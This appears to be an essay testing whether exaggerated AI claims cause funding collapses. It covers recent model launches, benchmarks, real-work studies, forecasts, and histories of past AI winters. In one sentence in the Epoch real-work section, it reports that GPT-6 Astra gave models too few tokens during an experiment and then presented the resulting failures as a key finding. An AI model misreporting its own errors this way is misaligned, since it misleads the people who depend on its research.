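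The DoNotPay case is the closest to the definition above. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, so an untested claim can be illegal even if nobody has shown it to be false. The agency faulted DoNotPay for having no evidence about the quality of its "lawyer".

The law is more lenient towards forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company from shareholders' lawsuits over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

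Vague superlatives usually escape liability for false advertising because US courts treat them as "puffery", praise so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was an opinion that nobody could prove or disprove. But the court thought it became a factual claim when Papa John's used it in advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the slogan affected what customers bought.

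A company that calls its model "the world's most intelligent" benefits from the same rule, because "intelligent" has no agreed measure. It takes a greater legal risk if it prints the phrase beside a table of scores.

A product's name can also overstate its ability. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by using the name "Autopilot" for a system that needs constant supervision. In early 2026 Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars there.

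Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against the writing tool Rytr, one of the original Operation AI Comply orders, saying it burdened innovation. That order concerned a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, so cancelling it left the rule against unsupported claims in place.

These cases confirm premise 1 for several small firms. They are weaker evidence about the big developers, which mostly make forecasts, publish real test scores and use superlatives.

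### GPT-5 and the "PhD-level expert"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. In February, Altman had told an audience in Berlin that he did not expect to be smarter than GPT-5, and at the launch he compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

The launch of GPT-5 went badly. One bar chart in the presentation gave a score of 52.8% a taller bar than a score of 69.1%, which Altman later called a "mega chart screwup". GPT-5 was made up of several models, and a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router failed on the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

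The loudest complaints were about GPT-5's personality. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, reports that users found it colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. One wrote that they had lost their "only friend overnight". OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days. At a dinner with reporters the following week, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." He concluded that a company cannot simply upgrade a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

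His admission was about how OpenAI introduced the model, and he did not say that the model was worse than promised. The evidence on ability is mixed. The research organisation METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier model o3. GPT-5 was therefore an improvement, roughly in line with the trend of the preceding year.

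The claim that GPT-5 was "an expert in anything" was still overstated. On the AA-Omniscience test of specialist knowledge, it gave about four wrong answers for every question it declined or partly answered. A human specialist who did not know the answer would say so more often.

The disappointment changed how some people saw the whole field. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, because organisations take a long time to adopt inventions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they addressed readers whom GPT-5 had "nudged" towards this position and told them that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis does not require models to stop improving, so the bad launch of one product hardly affects it.

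Roytburg also reports that a 27-year-old trader made $10,000 within hours of the launch by betting that Google's Gemini would beat GPT-5 in a popularity ranking, a small sign that expectations had run ahead. Altman told the reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

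Thirteen months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, and made larger promises about it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Brockman ended the press briefing with those words.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A researcher could test whether a system meets this definition by listing the kinds of paid work, estimating what each is worth, and comparing the system with people on enough of them to cover more than half the total value.

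Brockman did not claim that Astra had passed such a test. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, though Brockman personally thought "we're there". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports objections from Australian specialists.

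By the definition above, "OpenAI has built AGI" would be an overstated claim unless the company had evidence about most paid work. Brockman said something close to "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is nearer to sales talk. This replaces a testable definition with a feeling, so it is almost impossible to refute, but most people who saw the headlines did not see the qualifications. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks.

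The two scores in that title come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that test how efficiently a model learns to solve something new. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its second paragraph. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recorded 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system and 62.7% with its own standard harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out the model's moves. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real use more closely, and said it had not designed the changes for this test.

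Franzen notes that harnesses can matter a lot. In August the chip maker Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public set of 183 levels with its own system built around a model. So Astra's 99.9% is a true result for the model and its harness together, but buyers can learn more from its 62.7% about how it performs in the same setup as its competitors. Leaving the lower score out of the headline was a mild case of selective demonstration. Even so, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. It used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

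OpenAI's launch post also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but only some of the scores in the table below that phrase support the claim.

| Test in OpenAI's launch post | GPT-6 Astra | Best competitor listed |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
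| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks by text command) | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

On the last of these indexes, Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is hard to reconcile with a generational leap. But it gained 14.6 points on FrontierMath and more than 20 on Terminal-Bench. The post also called Astra the best model for software engineering so far, but Lee found that it trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined measure of that skill.

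When GPT-5 launched in 2025, the public noticed faults in a product that was about as strong as the trend predicted. Astra, launched in 2026, was a large advance in several fields, but claims about AI had grown faster than its abilities, and the launch came with the claim that AI could now do most paid work better than people.

### How well models do real work

The most direct way to test that claim is to give models paid work and judge the results as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with its own jobs, testing six models on 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result against a rubric of what they would expect from a human colleague.

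*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. They did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under study too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

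Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean automation is 65% complete. Every one of those tasks would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Suppose, as an invented example, a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. It meets 95% of the rubric on average but gets everything right only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). If the chance rises to 99%, it gets everything right 82% of the time. A four-point gain on the rubric more than doubles the number of tasks that need no repair, so the benefit to an employer can stay small for years and then rise quickly.

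In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

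No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October report, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The 11 tasks also come from a single research organisation, so they are weak evidence of how well models would do in other work, such as accountancy or plumbing.

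*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers more kinds of work. It collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges compared its work with the freelancer's. They counted a project as automated only if a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version as at least as good.

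The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of projects, or 6 in 240. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects in 240. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%. One day earlier, a reader commenting under the summary by Hong and colleagues had cited 2.5% as the best agent's result.

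An increase of that size in 13 months is strong evidence that models kept improving after GPT-5. But a model that fails nearly three in five freelance projects does not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Astra, the model Brockman was describing, failed almost four in five.

Models score lower on other tests. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published GDPx, a benchmark of tasks in well-paid fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%, but they designed the benchmark to be difficult for the strongest models and deliberately left out fields such as insurance and government. A low score on such a test does not show that models fell short of what was promised, unless someone had promised success on that kind of task.

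### The report that 95% of company pilots fail

The most widely quoted evidence of disappointment is about companies that use AI. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by researchers at Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. Newspapers reported the figure in August, soon after the launch of GPT-5, usually as "95% of AI pilots fail".

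The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 5% success figure refers to tools built or adapted for a particular company. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked and lasting effect.

Those numbers don't support the newspapers' version. If 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, then a quarter of those that ran one succeeded. The other 80% of organisations did not run a pilot. The report's figures were better for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 80% of organisations tried and about 40% adopted.

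Critics, among them Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objected that the report's evidence does not support its headline claim. Success depended on whether managers or users mentioned a marked effect on productivity or profit, so a company that saved some time but never measured it counted as having no return. The managers surveyed at AI conferences were also not a random sample. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that remember and learn, the kind of system the report recommended to companies.

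The headline obscured the survey's finding that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only about 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Some workers may therefore have finished their work sooner without the benefit appearing in any company's financial accounts.

The report's explanation for the failures also matters for premise 3. It attributed them mainly to tools that did not retain feedback or fit the way people worked, and less to the quality of the underlying models. Many projects evidently disappointed the companies that paid for them. But the pilots took place in 2024 and early 2025, when the best agents could complete almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to what companies could achieve with the models of late 2026.

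### Forecasts that were too low

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked forecasts from several groups against 18 months of results and found that most groups had underestimated AI's progress, which suggests that overstatement is not the general rule. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

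| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
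| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd traces some of the errors to the way people read a rising curve. Suppose a score doubles every few months, starting with a rise from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who adds two points each time expects 6%, 8% and 10%, but the actual scores are 8%, 16% and 32%. The early gain looked unimportant, although it was proportionally as large as a later one from 10% to 20%. Todd had also placed some forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

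The comparison is limited because Todd was one of the forecasters and most of the items are test scores and revenue, which are easy to measure. Companies sometimes train models for particular tests, as Hong and colleagues point out, so a score can rise faster than useful ability. Todd's median revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most forecasters who predicted effects on the wider economy correctly expected little change in output or employment.

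Todd's results count against premise 3 on tests, but they give it some support on the timing of company leaders' promises. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what a leader says will happen in six months has tended to take between six and 18 months.

### Which promises came true

Todd's rule fits a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that was right about the direction of change but too optimistic about the timing. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In October he said that the first part had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. His original words suggested something much broader, and most programmers elsewhere were still writing far more than a tenth of their own code.

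Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. At the end of October, the best agent could do 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Because he wrote "may", the forecast was not strictly false, but anyone who had planned a budget around it would have been disappointed. By November 2026 the score had risen to 41.3%, and the idea of agents joining the workforce looked reasonable for some kinds of work, about a year late. There is still little evidence that they have materially changed what companies produce.

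Some promises failed. GPT-5 was not an expert in everything a user might ask about, and GPT-6 Astra did not meet the test for AGI in OpenAI's charter. The firms in the AI-washing cases sold abilities their products did not have. Progress in mathematics, however, went far beyond what almost anyone had publicly promised.

An advance in ability can also go unnoticed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks but thinks it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most household uses. A customer who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails could read about solved theorems and still reasonably conclude that nothing had improved.

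Better models improve business results only after a delay, and sometimes not at all. A company has to find a suitable task, connect the model to its records, and decide who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes. A better model shortens only some of these steps. This is why the 41.3% result on freelance projects and the absence of a large effect on economic output can both be accurate. It is also why an investor in a company that sells AI to businesses could be disappointed in a year when the models exceeded almost every forecast.

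## What caused the AI winters

Premises 3 to 5 of the argument are that AI systems visibly fall short, that trust in the whole field then drops, and that funders withdraw. The usual evidence for them is the standard account of the AI winters, in which exaggerated promises caused one winter from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began around 1987. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which draws on interviews with researchers, gives this account, as does the best-known AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook describes companies of the late 1980s that "failed to deliver on extravagant promises".

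The historian Thomas Haigh accepts the second AI winter but not the first. His article *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in the same magazine, describes the 1980s as a bubble whose collapse began a two-decade slump.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with 250 dictionary entries, for word stems and endings, and six rules for choosing between meanings and ordering words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A code in its entry made the program look for a number in the entry for the word's ending. The number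 221 selected the first meaning and 222 the second. The ending *-a* had the number 222, so the program translated *ugla* as "angle".

Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that computers might translate several languages in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". According to the Journal of the Franklin Institute (1954), he also stressed that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one back. The newspapers mentioned how small the experiment was. His forecast still went beyond the evidence, because some 60 sentences chosen to suit the program were a poor test of how it would handle ordinary text.

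Over the next decade the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, then had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) assess the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing. After eight years the Georgetown team still needed editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. One system, given a Russian article on space biology, translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Another translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output had 29% lower comprehension and read 21% more slowly than readers of human translations.

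Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the ALPAC committee with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, thought the committee might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The committee put past spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks research in the United States received only $12–13 million, since the total also covered foreign work, conferences, the committee's own costs and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

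The committee also based its verdict on how little the government needed machine translation. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. After including the cost of readers' time, ALPAC found that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output for any document with more than 20 readers. Even a better program might have lost its sponsors under those conditions.

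The funding did not stop all at once, either. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown's had received no funds after 1963, while the University of Texas continued until 1975. Hutchins also finds the committee's comparison unfair because it compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954.

Some of the damage spread beyond machine translation, as we would expect from premise 4. A senior science committee feared that readers of the report would also stop funding computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer, so ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, wrote a separate recommendation to spend $2.5–3 million a year on it. For years afterwards, Hutchins writes, researchers kept quiet about any interest in machine translation. But the damage was mostly limited to that field, and the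 AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford continued to receive generous military funding.

### The Perceptron

In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the Perceptron, an early neural network, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed it with Navy money. He had shown the press only a computer simulation that learned, after about fifty tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

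Perceptrons later learned to recognise simple shapes, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of proofs about what they could not do. The best-known example takes a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

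$$w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum exceeds *t* and the fourth condition fails. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them. A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can do the task, but nobody then had a good way of training one.

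Neural network researchers struggled to find major funding in the 1970s and early 1980s, though the histories give no total for what they lost. Rivalry contributed as well as disappointment. Minsky and Papert belonged to a competing school, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by logical rules, and students of that school also wrote the textbooks. Haigh quotes a 1983 textbook that dismissed neural networks in two sentences. The Perceptron's failure therefore hurt one approach to AI while its competitor prospered, much as investors in the 2010s and 2020s moved from one AI business to the next.

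### The Lighthill report

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that these predictions helped persuade the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, to fund AI on an unprecedented scale. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted.

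The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, was published in 1973 and gave the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised". He objected to work, such as general-purpose robots, that was supposed to unite industrial automation and computer models of the brain in a science of machine intelligence. He did not object to automation or brain modelling themselves.

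His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program plans by trying every option and has 30 options at each step, it has to examine 900 sequences (30 × 30) to plan two steps ahead and about 590 trillion (30<sup>10</sup>) to plan ten. A computer 30 times faster can look only one step further. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore broke down on real ones.

The council printed replies alongside the survey (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). One was by Donald Michie, who led the AI laboratory at Edinburgh. In another, Christopher Longuet-Higgins proposed the name "cognitive science" for the study of the mind that he thought AI made possible. In the United States, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", published a *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial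 explosion from the start, and that Lighthill had left out the field's real subject, problem-solving itself, whether by people or machines. But he conceded that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and learns nothing general from it.

British AI research survived at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, until a new government programme, Alvey, began funding it again in 1983. Haigh gives no total for the cuts and doubts that Lighthill's survey caused cuts abroad. He reports that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the survey explains little about why the laboratory lost its funding, because the decision came first. Officials may have turned against the laboratory because of its promises, but a document written to support their decision is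 poor evidence of that.

### Defence money in the 1970s

The best testimony that exaggeration led to funding cuts comes from the United States. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, told Crevier that colleagues had been "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". He said they could not promise ARPA less in a new proposal than they had in the last one, so they promised more. He had heard that officials meant to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

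In 1971 the agency, soon renamed DARPA, began a speech-understanding programme that also ended in disappointment. Its written goal was a system that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In 1976 Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with an error rate of about 5%. But it relied on stored patterns of the sentences it might hear, so it could not follow a speaker who said something else. DARPA officials thought the researchers had promised a system that could take a pilot's spoken commands. They felt duped and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

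Harpy therefore met the stated target and still disappointed its sponsor. The chronology is also unclear, because the usual account dates the cancellation to 1974, two years before the final demonstrations. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA at the 1984 panel on the "dark ages" of AI, gave a different explanation in remarks that McDermott and colleagues printed. He was not at the agency in the 1970s, but from talking to people who were, he thought it had given up speech research in favour of newer projects, while most of its AI programme "stayed intact".

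DARPA's managers had given a few favoured laboratories large sums without formal competition or specified results. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while others date a first version to 1969. The law affected every field that DARPA supported, so AI researchers would have lost some of their freedom even if they had never exaggerated.

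### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh checks the idea of a first AI winter against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 23% a year during the supposedly coldest period, up from about 19% a year before it. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in English-language books throughout the decade.

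These figures measure interest rather than funding, and a researcher who had lost a large grant could still join an interest group for a small fee. They therefore do not refute Moravec's account of contracts, and Haigh does not claim that they do. The podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Researchers from those universities wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field.

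An AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest. By that definition, Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, at least in the United States, where interest nearly tripled. Britain is a better candidate. Neither side has produced a yearly total of spending on AI for the decade, which would show how much of the elite laboratories' loss other universities and sponsors made up.

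### Expert systems

In the 1980s, hopes for AI rested on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following if-then rules. For example, a program for assembling computer orders might have the rule "if the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller". Programmers interviewed specialists, wrote down their rules and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who led the movement, said that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

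XCON, the most famous expert system, checked and completed customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built it, and the first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) recalls "skyrocketing attendance" at AI conferences.

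Most buyers could not repeat DEC's success. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge and could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting their rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost $5.9 million a year. That is easy to justify if the systems saved $40 million a year, but some accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, or about $6.7 million a year, and the staff would have used up nearly all of that. Companies with fewer orders than DEC had less to save and still had to hire scarce, expensive specialists.

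Some programs worked but solved the wrong problem. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnoses well saves the doctor little time. Firms sold empty "shells" for customers to fill with their own rules, but found that customers wanted the rules already written.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas with impressive prototypes, and start-ups close to universities sold both. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived, so excitement about a new technology did not doom it. Customers could run a database with staff they already had or could easily hire, but they mostly could not run an expert system that way.

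### Lisp machines

Researchers wrote most AI programs in a language called Lisp, and several companies, including Symbolics and Texas Instruments, sold expensive computers that ran it quickly. In 1987 that market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp and cost much less. Most of the specialist firms had failed by the early 1990s.

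The Lisp machines worked as their makers had promised, but customers left because a cheaper product did the same job. They would have left even if nobody in AI had exaggerated. Disappointment with expert systems could have made things worse only by reducing the number of people who wanted to run Lisp.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Garvey puts its budget at $500 million. Feigenbaum praised the project at its launch in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn that it threatened the United States. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book making the same argument. Garvey argues that funders no longer believed promises about AI, so Feigenbaum gave them another reason to pay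 for it, which was to stop Japan from succeeding first.

The warning about the Japanese project was very effective at winning government funding elsewhere. DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Britain started Alvey, and the European Community started a programme worth $1.5 billion over five years. The Japanese project had no plans for commercial products and came nowhere near dominating the industry. But it ran its full term, and the claim that it would bring Japan economic supremacy came largely from Feigenbaum and McCorduck.

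DARPA had told Congress that Strategic Computing would lead directly to military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as one of the tests. Speech recognition went well, but the vehicle did not, and DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, had a low opinion of expert systems and cut AI funding deeply, though Haigh gives no figure. Haigh adds that the Reagan administration's budget reductions played a part, and that DARPA moved its computing money to high-performance machines for numerical work.

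A different official might have waited longer for a return. After DARPA had lost patience, a logistics planning program that grew out of its AI research helped move American forces in the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA later said that this one program had repaid its entire investment in AI.

In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) blames earlier cuts in government funding as well as cheap hardware. The cuts have a delayed effect, because research that goes unfunded in one decade produces no new products in the next. Hendler also blames AI researchers for disowning their own successes. On the 1984 panel, for example, Roger Schank told a businessman whose company had set up a four-person AI group that he would be happier if the man said he had "some smart programmers". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University wanted AI to take some credit for such work. The field's reputation suffers if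 its failures count as AI but its successes count as ordinary software.

### Rule counts as size figures

An expert system's number of rules resembled a model's number of parameters, in that it was easy to count and looked like a measure of knowledge. Chandrasekaran complained in 1984 of people who thought that all they needed was more of the same: "Let's run 30,000 rules. Let's run 50,000 frames." (A frame was a structured description of a type of object or event.)

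Rule-based systems also became harder to maintain as they grew. XCON went from 480 rules to roughly 10,000 by the end of the decade, which raised the number of pairs that might conflict from about 115,000 to about 50 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find those that do. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to teach a computer common sense, now has 30 million rules. Lenat had expected that after some 2,000 person-years of work it would know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

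The Fifth Generation project's headline target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when existing computers managed perhaps 100,000 at best. An inference is a single "if this, then that" step, so the target measured hardware speed, like Cerebras's petaflops, rather than model size, like GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. By 1992 the project's parallel machines had reached about the lower end of the target, according to their designers, but they did not reason like people.

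Specialists did use figures for the size of AI systems, and some misread them, but there is little sign that the public did. Feigenbaum's selling point was that a system needed only a few hundred rules, and an audience member in 1984 complained about magazine articles on "machines that can think". The 1980s are a fair precedent for overstated claims about ability but a weak one for overstated claims about size.

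### What the 1984 panel predicted

The printed discussion does not show the panel predicting a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from AI researchers to the press and then to funders, though many accounts credit the panel with this prediction. The Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence's *AI Winter* (2021) attributes the idea to Crevier, who wrote after the event.

Schank thought the press was irrelevant and expected the trouble to come from large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read one book on the subject. He predicted that the groups would produce too little, the companies' presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, and research money would dry up. John McDermott, the builder of XCON, disagreed. He described four kinds of false expectation, such as that AI is easy to build or that a good system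 never makes mistakes, and argued that a customer who discovers the truth becomes better informed and carries on. Ohlander expected a shake-out among companies and steady or growing government support.

Schank was right that many corporate AI groups would disappoint, but nobody has shown that their complaints caused DARPA's cuts. John McDermott was too hopeful about customers, and Ohlander was too hopeful about his own agency. The press seems to have lost interest after funding fell. Mentions of AI and expert systems in books were still near their peak in the late 1980s, when DARPA was already cutting, and fell steeply in the 1990s. But books take a year or two to write, so newspaper coverage may have declined earlier.

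Drew McDermott, who opened the discussion, described a worst case five years in the future. Only parts of it had come true by the end of the decade, although Haigh writes that it was "taking place just as described".

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA abandoned the vehicle and cut other AI work, but speech recognition went well |
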